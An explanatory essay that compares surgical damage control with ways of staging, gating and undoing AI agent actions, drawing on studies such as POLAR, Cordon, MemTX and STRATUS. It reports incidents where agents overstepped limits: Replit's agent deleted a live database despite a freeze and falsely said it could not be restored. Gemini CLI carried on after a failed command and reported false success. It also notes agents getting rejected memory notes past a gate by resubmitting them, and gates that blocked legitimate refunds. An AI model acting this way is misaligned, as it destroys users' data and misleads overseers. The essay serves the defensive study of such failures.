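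On the other hand, the checkpoint may be safer than its score indicates. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that for the remaining 9 to 12.5 percent of hazardous requests, the agent declined on its own before calling a tool. The score counts these refusals as misses even though, on this account, nothing dangerous happened.

### Fixed rules or the agent's judgement

A fixed rule has the clear advantage of giving the same answer every time. Nobody has measured this consistency in surgeons, but Liu and colleagues measured it in two models by running the whole benchmark three times. On tasks where the agent should have stopped, GPT-5.5's result changed between runs in 16 percent of cases and Kimi K2.5's in 37 percent, even though Kimi K2.5 ran on a setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. An overseer who sees such an agent stop correctly once has therefore learned less than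 it seems about what the agent will do next time.

Rules also work when the agent has the evidence and carries on regardless, which was the most common failure. Their weakness is that they can miss context. The Canadian surgeons had good reason to treat two patients with the same readings differently. A rule can also depend on a check that looks at the wrong thing. In one of Liu's tasks, location records placed a person at two points about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, too far to walk. One model used a verification tool that compared only the times, and declared the records consistent when they passed. A rule requiring records to pass that check would have missed the error, much as a laboratory test on warmed blood can miss a cold patient's clotting failure.

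It makes sense to divide the signs by whether ordinary software can detect them. A program can establish that a tool has failed, that two counts differ or that nobody has tested the backup, so fixed rules should cover these signs. Judging whether an instruction is ambiguous, or whether "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed" amounts to approval, takes some understanding of language. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have a second model judge approval without seeing the agent's reasoning, so that whatever misled the agent is less likely to mislead the second model too.

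The agent should be free to stage an action even when no rule requires it, because its own judgement is still useful for problems that nobody listed. But only an overseer should be able to waive a rule that applies. This arrangement will cause some unnecessary pauses, and too many of those are harmful. If overseers keep waiving the same trigger and the repairs turn out to be sound, the operator should move the threshold or drop the sign.

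## The first stage: limiting harm with actions that can be undone

A trigger shows that a decision needs staging, but not what to do first. For the abdomen, surgeons have settled on a few fast, crude measures, each of which stops a particular kind of harm and leaves work for a later operation.

### Packs, tubes, ties and covers

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves undone | What the team must do later |
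|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a torn liver | Bleeding from veins and torn surfaces | The tear itself, and often any bleeding artery | Take out every pad and check for new bleeding |
| Bridging a cut artery with a tube | Bleeding, and loss of blood supply to the limb | Repair of the artery | Replace the tube with a graft |
| Closing off torn bowel | Spillage into the abdomen | The bowel stays in separate pieces | Rejoin it, or bring an end out through the skin |
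| Covering the open abdomen | A dangerous rise in pressure | Closure of the abdominal wall | Change the cover, then close the wall |

Stitches hold poorly in a badly torn liver, so surgeons instead pack cloth pads around it to press the torn surfaces together and let clots form. Packing often fails to stop bleeding from a torn artery, which a surgeon may have to tie off or a radiologist may have to block from the inside. Removing the pads too soon can restart the bleeding, and leaving them in too long raises the risk of abscesses, which helped give packing its bad reputation.

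If a bullet cuts the main artery to a leg, the muscle begins to die within hours. Sewing in a graft takes time, so the surgeon can instead slide a plastic tube into the two cut ends and tie it in place, which restores the blood supply in minutes. The tube may clot or slip, and a surgeon must later replace it, usually with a piece of the patient's own vein. Tying off the artery would be quicker and stop the bleeding just as well, but the patient could lose the leg.

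When the bowel is torn, the surgeon ties or staples it shut on either side of the hole and often cuts out the damaged stretch. Risinger and Smith, who write about abdominal emergencies other than injuries, advise against rejoining the ends, fitting a feeding tube or forming a stoma (an opening that brings the bowel out through the skin) in the first operation. In randomised trials of perforated diverticulitis, in which a pouch in the colon bursts, a two-stage approach led to fewer leaking joins and fewer stomas. These results suggest that delay leads to a better repair, but not that it saves lives.

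The cover is typically a plastic sheet over the bowel with an absorbent layer and suction on top, and surgeons can make one from ordinary operating-room supplies. It gives swollen bowel room to expand. But Risinger and Smith regard the open abdomen as the main source of complications in damage control. The edges of the abdominal wall pull apart, and a passage can form between the bowel and the skin.

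### A rule for the first action

These measures suggest a rule that could apply outside surgery. A first action should be quick, stop the harm from growing, keep later choices open, and come with a written list of what somebody must remove or replace.

Staging postpones only the repair, so the first stage still has to stop the harm quickly. Risinger and Smith cite a retrospective study of perforated stomach and duodenal ulcers in which mortality rose by 6 percent for each hour that surgeons took to control the leak. If the first stage takes as long as the full repair would, it loses most of its purpose.

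Surgeons strongly prefer to keep choices open, but they make exceptions. They remove dead bowel in the first operation, even though this is permanent, because dead bowel will never recover and leaving it in place spreads infection. When they can't tell whether a section is dead, they may leave it and check it again later. An irreversible first action is therefore reasonable if the harm is growing, no reversible action would stop it, and there is little doubt about what the action would destroy.

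The written list is easy to overlook. Surgical teams normally count their sponges before closing to make sure that none stays inside, but packing deliberately leaves some there. The surgeons who put eight sponges around the liver of the man with gunshot wounds had to make sure that whoever reopened him, perhaps a different team on a different shift, would know to look for eight.

### Four classes of agent action

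To follow the rule, an agent's operator has to know which actions leave a way back. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort them into four classes, adapting an idea from database research of the 1980s:

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Leaves the outside world as it was | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
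| Compensable | Nothing undoes it, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction; booking a ticket and cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or the remedy costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data; a settled payment |

The paper calls the first class of actions "idempotent", which could mislead a programmer. An idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent does it once or twice. Deleting a file is idempotent, but it can cause harm.

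Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's past actions limit its flexibility, however capable the model is. If a user changes the request after the agent has sent an email, the correction has a downside that planning can't remove. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but their experiments show roughly how much difference it makes in practice.

In one experiment, agents did three simulated jobs, such as planning an event, and the user's request changed immediately after the first step that the agent couldn't exactly undo. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps, while going back only to the first step that conflicted with the new request scored 3.07 and discarded 0.8. The agent could keep its searches and drafts because they came before anything hard to undo.

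In another test, a scripted stand-in replaced the model and the researchers varied when the user's change came. If it came before any compensable or irreversible step, going back carried no penalty. Once the agent had taken all of those steps, even a full restart couldn't fully recover. This favours leaving such steps until last. The results are weaker evidence that going back works well, because with Claude Haiku 4.5 it scored 2.07, while ignoring the user's change scored 2.08.

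### The same action in a different class

An action's class depends on the circumstances. For example, an agent can change any word in a draft email and change it back. Once the email is sent, the action is at best compensable, and how well a correction works depends on what the recipient has already done. If the email disclosed a password or a patient's diagnosis, a correction can't remedy the disclosure.

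Deletion varies even more, because it can be undone only while a working backup exists. On Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent, a customer who removes a live database by mistake can ask for it back within seven days, after which Replit deletes it permanently. For deleted rows, Replit's *Data recovery* sets the limit at 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan.

An action's class also depends on the available tools. Zhai and colleagues class payments as irreversible, but a shop whose agent can issue card refunds would reasonably call many of them compensable. The software therefore has to look up the facts that determine the class, such as the age of the last tested backup, shortly before each call, because an operator can't rely on a label assigned to each tool once.

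### Finding the way back before acting

Researchers were trying to teach agents this kind of caution before language models could use tools. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to estimate whether they could return to their starting state. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order in which events usually occur. A vase is often whole and then broken, but never the other way round, so breaking it is probably irreversible. The same year, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained agents to recognise risky states and steer back from them.

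An operator who buys access to a finished language model usually can't retrain it like this, and recent work builds more of the caution into the surrounding software. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs those compensating actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026), which repairs cloud services, records executed actions so that a separate agent can undo them after a failure.

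POLAR looks for the recovery sequence before it allows the action. It works as follows:

1. A person who knows the domain writes down, for every tool that changes something, what would undo it, under what conditions and with what loss.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the software reads the current state of the database and looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores whatever confidence the person assigned to it. A compensating step scores less, according to what it can't recover. A call that uses something up for good, or sends something outside the system, scores 0.
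4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If that is below 0.80, or no sequence exists, the software blocks the call.

For example, a compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10 percent scores 0.855, which is enough for the agent to go ahead. With a loss of 20 percent, it would score 0.76, which is too low.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 means the model completed every task correctly.

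| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

POLAR raised the score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weak models handling airline bookings. The two strongest models did worse with it at both the airline and the shop. At the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have had a right to request.

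The search for a recovery sequence may not have produced even the airline gains. In one variation, Kang and colleagues let the software accept only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so the software blocked nearly every change. Qwen3 8B's score rose by 0.087 with this near-total ban and by 0.080 with the full version of POLAR. Weak agents may make so many bad changes that blocking nearly all changes is an improvement. The test also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody ran the recovery sequences to see whether they worked.

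A gate that checks only whether an action can be undone would always block the final action of a staged plan, as if a surgeon could pack the liver but never close the abdomen. That check seems better suited to choosing the first action. Before the final action, the agent needs evidence that it is correct and that someone with authority has approved it.

### Replit and Gemini, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent when the agent deleted the live database. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had direct access to the live data because development and production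 shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*) that the agent had hallucinated this answer. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement rather than rely on it.

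The deletion was reversible, but it could have become permanent in practice if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up. Operators should therefore classify an action using the backup system and test restores, never the agent's description. The agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so this one is weak evidence of the cause.

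Replit has since separated the two databases. The agent can now read a copy of the live data but can't modify the original. It can still change the structure of the development database, and publishing the application applies those changes to the live one. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Restoring the live data doesn't restore the application's code, so a user who restores one may also have to restore the other.

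The second case happened in the same month and ended worse. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move the files into a new subfolder. According to Vanlightly, the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success.

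If the destination folder does not exist, a move command may instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. Files moved one after another can then each overwrite the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which relies on Gupta's report, records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files and that attempts to reverse them failed.

Moving a file is normally reversible, since the agent can move it back. Here the missing folder made it irreversible. Listing the destination after the first move would have exposed the problem without changing any files. Copying the files, checking the copies and only then deleting the originals would have been safer still.

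When Gupta asked the agent to put the files back, it looked for them where it believed it had put them. Vanlightly argues that an agent in this state shouldn't attempt repairs, because the mistaken beliefs that caused the damage also affect the repairs. The agent's log is still useful to whoever does the repair.

These are two users' accounts of products from mid-2025, so we can't tell from them how often agents do this now. Not every such case ends with a rollback. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

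### The first action for the order database

In the online shop, nobody yet knows which program is writing the bad rows. Here is how three possible first actions compare:

| First action | Stops the harm growing? | Quick? | Keeps choices open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all writes, then copy the database | Yes | Yes, unless the database is very large | Yes |
| Delete the obvious duplicates | No | Yes | No |
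| Restore last night's backup over the live database | No | Fairly | No |

The right choice is to block writes and then take a copy, because a copy taken first would miss whatever arrived before the block. The Replit case suggests that the block should be a change to the database's permissions that covers the agent too, since the agent can ignore an instruction not to write. It also suggests that the copy should be somewhere the agent can't alter, and that someone should load it to make sure it works.

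Restoring the backup at this stage would be a mistake, even though it looks like an undo and would remove the bad rows at once. The faulty program is still running and would write more of them. The shop takes $10,000 of orders an hour, so restoring a 12-hour-old backup would also erase its records of $120,000 in sales, along with the evidence of which program was at fault. Once the writes are blocked and a tested copy of the damaged database is saved, the backup can be restored later and the restore can be undone if necessary.

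During the block, the shop may also be able to collect new orders in a separate queue instead of turning customers away, much as the surgeon's tube bypasses the damaged part. If the queue saved 80 percent of the orders, a four-hour hold would cost $13,000 instead of $45,000. The queue would then be worth having if setting it up and merging it back in cost less than $32,000. If the operator already knew which program was faulty, stopping only that program would be better still.

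Each of these measures goes on a list. The entries below are invented.

| Temporary measure | Who removes it | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on writes | Database administrator | Once the overseer accepts the repair; review after four hours | Restore the original permissions |
| Order queue | Sales manager | Straight after the block ends | Load the orders and check them against stock |
| Copy of the damaged database | Data protection officer | 30 days after the repair | Delete it, because it contains customers' details |

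Ordinary software can write much of this list automatically. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests, according to IT Brew, that a fixed script should carry out critical changes and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. For the block, that file would record who could write to the database beforehand, so the administrator wouldn't have to reconstruct the permissions from memory.

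At the review time, the system should alert a person rather than lift the block automatically, since the faulty program might start writing again, much as a liver may bleed if the pads are removed too early. Every line of the list still needs a name and a time, because temporary fixes that nobody removes are a common way for staging to fail.

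## Software that holds an agent's actions until they are checked

Blocking writes protects the shop's order database, but the agent could still use other tools to email customers about their "duplicate" orders, or refund their cards, before anyone has checked which orders are duplicates. Several research groups have built software that sits between an agent and its tools and controls when actions take effect. Much of it adapts ideas from databases, which have had to handle half-finished work for decades.

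### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the agent deletes a duplicate order and then corrects the stock count. Without a transaction, a power failure between the two steps would leave the count wrong. In a transaction, the database normally hides both changes from other programs until it commits them, which makes them permanent. If anything goes wrong before the commit, the database rolls back, leaving the data as it was.

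Transactions suit short jobs. A long transaction can badly slow a busy system or force it to undo other work that depended on that transaction, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each one with a compensating action that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

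RAC adds sagas to existing agents. It logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. On complex problems, methods in which a language model plans the recovery used at least 1.5 times as much time and text as RAC. But if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous for an email tool, which may have no compensating action because a sent email can't be undone.

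Neither method can fully undo an email or a payment. A database can't roll them back once they have left the system, and a saga can only follow up with a correction or a refund, which may come too late. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines an all-or-nothing rule for agents, under which the system rolls back or compensates for all "recoverable" effects of a failed task. That wording excludes effects that can't be recovered, and the only protection against those is to check the action before it is sent.

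### Keeping messages in an outbox

Cordon is a system that does this. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads a log that happens to contain a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note about the repair and drafts a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may leak the key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

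1. **Prepare.** The agent's changes to files go into a private copy, where the agent can see them but nobody else can. The message goes into an outbox. Cordon also records which results came from which, so it knows that the message derives from a log with a key in it.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the changes and messages together against what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the operator's policy allows. If a person has to approve something, the approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.
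3. **Commit or abort.** If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Cordon can't take back a message it has released. If it crashes while sending a refund, it won't send the refund again without evidence that the first attempt failed, because the customer might otherwise receive two.

An outbox also delays questions. If the agent needs to ask a customer whether a repeat order is genuine, the outbox holds the question until the rest of the task is done, so the agent can't get an answer while it is working. The operator would have to let the agent ask first, as a separate task.

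Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, one for each pairing of nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as mass deletion or leaking a secret. Without protection, the agent took the harmful action in all 45. The existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Each existing defence was tested on only five tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how well several would work together.

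Cordon left the agent's performance on ordinary work about the same, so it doesn't appear to have stopped all 45 simply by blocking everything. On a set of customer service tasks, the agent scored 90 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On command-line tasks, it scored 100 percent either way.

Cordon also restored files after failed jobs. In all 15 trials, it removed every unwanted change and the work could resume. The best alternative using Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, succeeded in 12. It failed when the agent had changed who was allowed to use a file, which Git doesn't fully record. Cordon's guarantees apply only to changes that pass through it. It blocks tools it can't monitor, or records that they are outside its protection.

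### Holding back conclusions

An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still be wrong about who qualifies for one. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling what agents write to their shared memory. In its example, a lookup tool reports that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and a support agent records this in the shared memory. Another agent could then read the note and pay the refund before anyone discovers that the tool was wrong.

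MemTX marks each new note as tentative. Before committing a note, it checks that the writer was confident enough or the source authoritative enough, that the note hasn't expired, that it doesn't conflict with other notes, and that nobody is withdrawing anything it was based on. While tentative notes are pending, MemTX blocks irreversible calls such as refunds. If a committed note later proves false, MemTX withdraws the conclusions that agents drew from it and lists any irreversible actions that followed.

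Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without. They also ran 24 refund episodes to see whether bad notes led to wrong payments. The closest competitor was a version of Cordon that they had modified so it could withdraw notes.

| Model | Cases passed, MemTX | Cases passed, extended Cordon | Harmful episodes, MemTX | Harmful episodes, extended Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 0% | 25% |
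| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 0% | 25% |

With MemTX, 93 to 98 percent of legitimate actions went through, depending on the model. Across all nine methods in the study, including some with no gate, the range was 91 to 98 percent. Most of the missing actions were therefore probably failures by the models rather than actions that MemTX wrongly blocked.

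These results come from a lenient form of the gate. A stricter form also requires at least one note that has passed a further level of vetting. When Li and colleagues applied the stricter gate to every transaction and few notes had reached that level, agents passed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 cases in a harder set. When the existing notes had already been vetted, the strict gate made almost no difference for four of the five models. If an operator turns on a strict gate before building up vetted notes, it will probably stop a lot of sound work.

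MemTX checks how a note reached memory, which doesn't guarantee that the note is true. Some agents got an outdated note accepted by resubmitting it after MemTX rejected it. In another group of cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from, and all nine methods failed in every one.

The refund episodes also show that a system's score can depend heavily on who writes the test. The original Cordon had a perfect score in its creators' own tests, but in Li and colleagues' reimplementation it allowed harm in half of the episodes on four of the five models. Both results can be right, since Cordon was not designed to vet memory, but MemTX's perfect score might likewise not carry over to tests written by others. Even if the 24 episodes were a random sample of real work, zero harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 12 percent.

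Agents that write research reports have a similar problem. They may settle on an answer early and then search mainly for evidence that fits it. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, have a second model assess each conclusion before the agent adopts it. In the simpler form of their rule, the risk is

risk = irreversibility × (1 − chance that later research would expose a mistake)

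Irreversibility is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how far the conclusion rules out alternatives, how much conflicting evidence it suppresses and how much work it would take to undo. The software blocks a conclusion if the risk reaches 0.35. A conclusion with an irreversibility of 0.6 would pass if later research had a 50 percent chance of exposing a mistake (a risk of 0.30), but not if the chance were 20 percent (a risk of 0.48). A blocked agent can keep looking for evidence. If new evidence contradicts a conclusion the agent has already adopted, the software withdraws that conclusion and whatever depended on it, and keeps the rest.

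With GPT-4o as the agent, later evidence invalidated 31.7 percent of adopted conclusions without DeepRewind and 13.1 percent with it. When the researchers started the agent on the least plausible of five beliefs, the figures were 46.4 and 20.2 percent. The reports also improved, which suggests that the agent did not lower this rate just by adopting safe, trivial conclusions. Across four models and two sets of 100 tasks, reports produced with DeepRewind included on average 3.6 percentage points more of the findings they should have contained, and slightly fewer unsupported ones.

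Abaskohi and colleagues did not check whether the second model's predictions were accurate, and they reported the best of the few settings they tried, which probably overstates the result. The tests also had no irreversible effects outside the report. They support waiting for better evidence before drawing a conclusion, but they don't measure how much damage the delay would prevent when an agent acts on its conclusions.

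### Acting first and undoing what fails

Sometimes an agent can't check an action without taking it. An engineer may not know whether restarting part of a failing cloud service will fix the problem until after the restart. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets its agent experiment on the live service, but in bounded attempts that the agent can undo.

STRATUS first records the state of the service and scores the severity of the fault as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes; otherwise it undoes them all. For example, moving work off a failing machine might raise the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS would keep the repair. Installing a faulty version of a program might raise the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS would restore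 the old version. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the score after any completed attempt can't be higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is difficult for some applications and for anything outside the system. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. Customers using the service while the score is at 30 still suffer the worse fault, even if STRATUS fixes it minutes later. The score also includes only what the monitoring detects, and the servers might all look healthy even if an agent had deleted genuine orders from the shop's database.

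On two sets of simulated cloud faults, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents, and the STRATUS paper credits undo and retry for much of the system's ability to solve complex problems. A later benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), makes the size of that contribution harder to judge. It shares several creators with STRATUS and tested agents on 90 faults, three times each. Some runs included noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault.

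| Agent | Model | Faults fixed, no noise | Faults fixed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

STRATUS scored highest in the tests without noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry. But its lead over Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, was about 8 runs out of 270, which could easily be chance. With noise, STRATUS did much worse than Claude Code. The undo rule may be part of the reason, since an unrelated alert in the middle of a good repair could make the repair look harmful. The benchmark can't confirm this or show what STRATUS would score without undo, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

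There is better evidence that repeated attempts make up for poor diagnosis. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still fixed 61.5 percent of the faults it had initially misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts on those faults and 1.9 on the others. Claude Code fixed 54 percent of the faults it had misdiagnosed, so an agent doesn't need STRATUS's form of undo to recover from a wrong guess. Undo matters most when a wrong guess could make the next attempt harder.

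Few systems seem able to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memory or other state between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from mistakes in it. Ding and colleagues describe the collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, but an operator still shouldn't assume that an agent comes with an undo function.

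### Whether safer interfaces prevent collateral damage

An operator could also give the agent tools that make mistakes less likely. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) built a simulated telecommunications network with about 25 nodes and many customers' services, and gave an agent the same jobs through different interfaces. The most basic interface was a raw command line. The most structured let the agent request a complete service on a form, and software then made the changes as one transaction, tested them and reversed them if the test failed.

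They set out six hypotheses before the experiment, and the pilot results bear on only some of them:

| Hypothesis about more structured interfaces | Pilot result |
|---|---|
| They reduce damage to other customers' services | No damage with any interface |
| They help the agent recover from errors | With injected faults, 4 of 4 jobs succeeded, against 0 of 4 on the command line |
| They eventually limit what the agent can do | Not tested |
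| They make work cheaper | 3 steps against 40, though the command-line agent had hit its limit |
| They help weaker models more | Not tested, because all runs used one model |
| The gain comes from transactions and undo, not from the form itself | Not separated |

The clearest result came from a job that involved adding, moving and removing a customer's sites. The agent succeeded in all six attempts with the structured interface and in none with the command line. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven in about 3 percent of such experiments. The results under injected faults are harder to interpret because the faults also made it harder for the command-line agent to see the state of the network.

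The hypothesis about collateral damage remains open. The agents damaged nothing in 88 runs, but only 10 of those runs used the structured interface. Ten runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate as high as 26 percent, and Bracciale and colleagues say the standard for real networks is around one in 100,000. They think the network prevented damage by keeping each customer's traffic separate, and the agents tended to give up rather than break something. The shop could apply the same principle by giving the repair agent an account that can change only the affected table. That would limit the damage if the checks failed, although the agent could still delete the wrong rows in that table.

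### What staging cost in these tests

Staging is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the same effort would prevent in some other way. The studies report some of the costs. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and operators usually pay for them.

| Staged system | Comparison | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon, with every request approved | Same agent without Cordon | 23% more time, 28% fewer tokens |
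| MemTX | Other memory systems | Similar time, up to 14% more tokens |
| DeepRewind | Same agent without DeepRewind | 14% more time, about 4 to 7% more tokens |
| STRATUS, no noise | Claude Code with the same model | 10% more time, 45% fewer tokens |
| Structured network interface | Command line | 89% fewer tokens |

Some of these savings would not occur in ordinary work. Cordon used fewer tokens partly because it stopped risky tasks early, and all the tasks in that comparison were risky. The figure for the network interface leaves out the engineering needed to build it.

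The comparisons probably underestimate the losses from waiting as well. Cordon's approvals took only about 12 seconds per task on average. In the shop, the orders lost during the four-hour check would be by far the largest cost. None of the comparisons includes such losses, because nobody was depending on the simulated systems.

Evidence from real use is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, reports that evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Apart from studies of agents that run cloud services, it identifies only one study of agent applications in production.

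The studies therefore show that software can hold or reverse many kinds of agent action without ruining performance on simulated tasks. They are much weaker evidence that staging is better than acting at once with the same resources. A fairer test would run the same agent on identical copies of the shop's database under three conditions. The agent would repair the database immediately in the first and stage the repair in the second. In the third, it would act without a hold but could use the tokens and staff time that staging requires to check its work as it went. The test would need to count lost orders as well as wrongly deleted ones. If the second and third conditions did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra checking, and the shop could get it without holding anything back.

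## The holding period: what to restore, what to check and when to finish

Extra checking helps only if somebody does it before waiting does too much harm. Intensive care staff face the same constraint. They need time to prepare a patient for the second operation, but an open abdomen becomes harder to close the longer they take.

### What intensive care restores

Staff warm the patient and give blood products to correct clotting and replace lost red cells. They limit salt solution, which makes the bowel swell, and keep measuring the pressure in the abdomen because it can rise dangerously even under a loose cover. *Damage Control Surgery in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, a review that covers severe pelvic bleeding, gives numerical targets:

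| Measurement | Target |
|---|---|
| Core temperature | Above 36 °C |
| Blood pH | Above 7.25 |
| Base deficit, a measure of surplus acid | Below 4 mEq/L |
| Fibrinogen, a clotting protein | Above 200 mg/dL |
| Standard clotting times | Less than 1.5 times normal |
| Platelets | Above 75,000 per microlitre |

A patient who meets all of these may still be quite ill. Healthy people usually have at least 150,000 platelets per microlitre, and a pH of 7.27 would be low enough to trigger staging on the list that Rice studied. But the patient's pH may be falling when the surgeon sees 7.27 during the first operation, while staff in intensive care hope to see it rise.

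Other guidance describes readiness less exactly. The hospital protocol *Damage control surgery* calls for a normal temperature, corrected clotting and a stable circulation, and gives the expected time as 48 to 72 hours. Sava, Alam and colleagues, in *Western Trauma Association critical decisions in trauma*, also look for signs that the organs are getting enough blood again, such as a clearer mind and more urine. They advise surgeons to operate again as soon as the patient has recovered enough, and ideally to remove any packs within 24 hours.

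Some patients have to return to surgery before they are ready. If blood keeps filling the dressing or the haemoglobin keeps falling, surgeons should look for a bleeding vessel they can repair. But Sava and colleagues warn that reopening the abdomen often achieves nothing when the patient is bleeding because the blood won't clot.

### What each hour of delay costs

To close the abdomen properly, surgeons have to stitch together the fascia, the tough layer of the abdominal wall. *Time to first take-back operation predicts successful primary fascial closure* (2014) followed 499 damage control patients at 14 major trauma centres. The median time to the second operation was 36 hours, and surgeons closed the fascia in 65.5 percent of patients. Beyond 24 hours, each additional hour before the second operation was associated with 1.1 percent lower odds of closure, after adjustment for differences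 in the patients, the fluids they received and the first operation.

An hour's delay makes little difference, but returning at 48 hours instead of 24 would lower the odds of closure by about 23 percent. A patient's chance of closure would fall from 65 percent, for example, to about 59 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 41 percent. Patients who returned after 48 hours also had more abdominal complications (odds ratio 1.80), a difference of borderline statistical significance.

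A second study, *Time is domain* (Kwon, Krause and colleagues, 2021), reports much more alarming figures. It analysed 368 patients from 15 centres, about 70 percent of whom were injured. Compared with patients who returned to the operating room within 24 hours, the odds of closure were 78 percent lower for those who returned at 24 to 36 hours, 91 percent lower at 36 to 48 hours and 98 percent lower after 48 hours. Returning at 12 hours was no better than returning at 24. Each additional operation was associated with 91.5 percent lower odds of closure.

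These figures are hard to reconcile with the first study, or with the second study's eventual closure rate of 92.9 percent. The discrepancy probably arises because Kwon and colleagues were studying how soon closure happened. A surgeon can't close an abdomen until the patient is back in the operating room, so a late return delays closure almost by definition. The 14-centre study is a better guide to whether a late return prevents closure.

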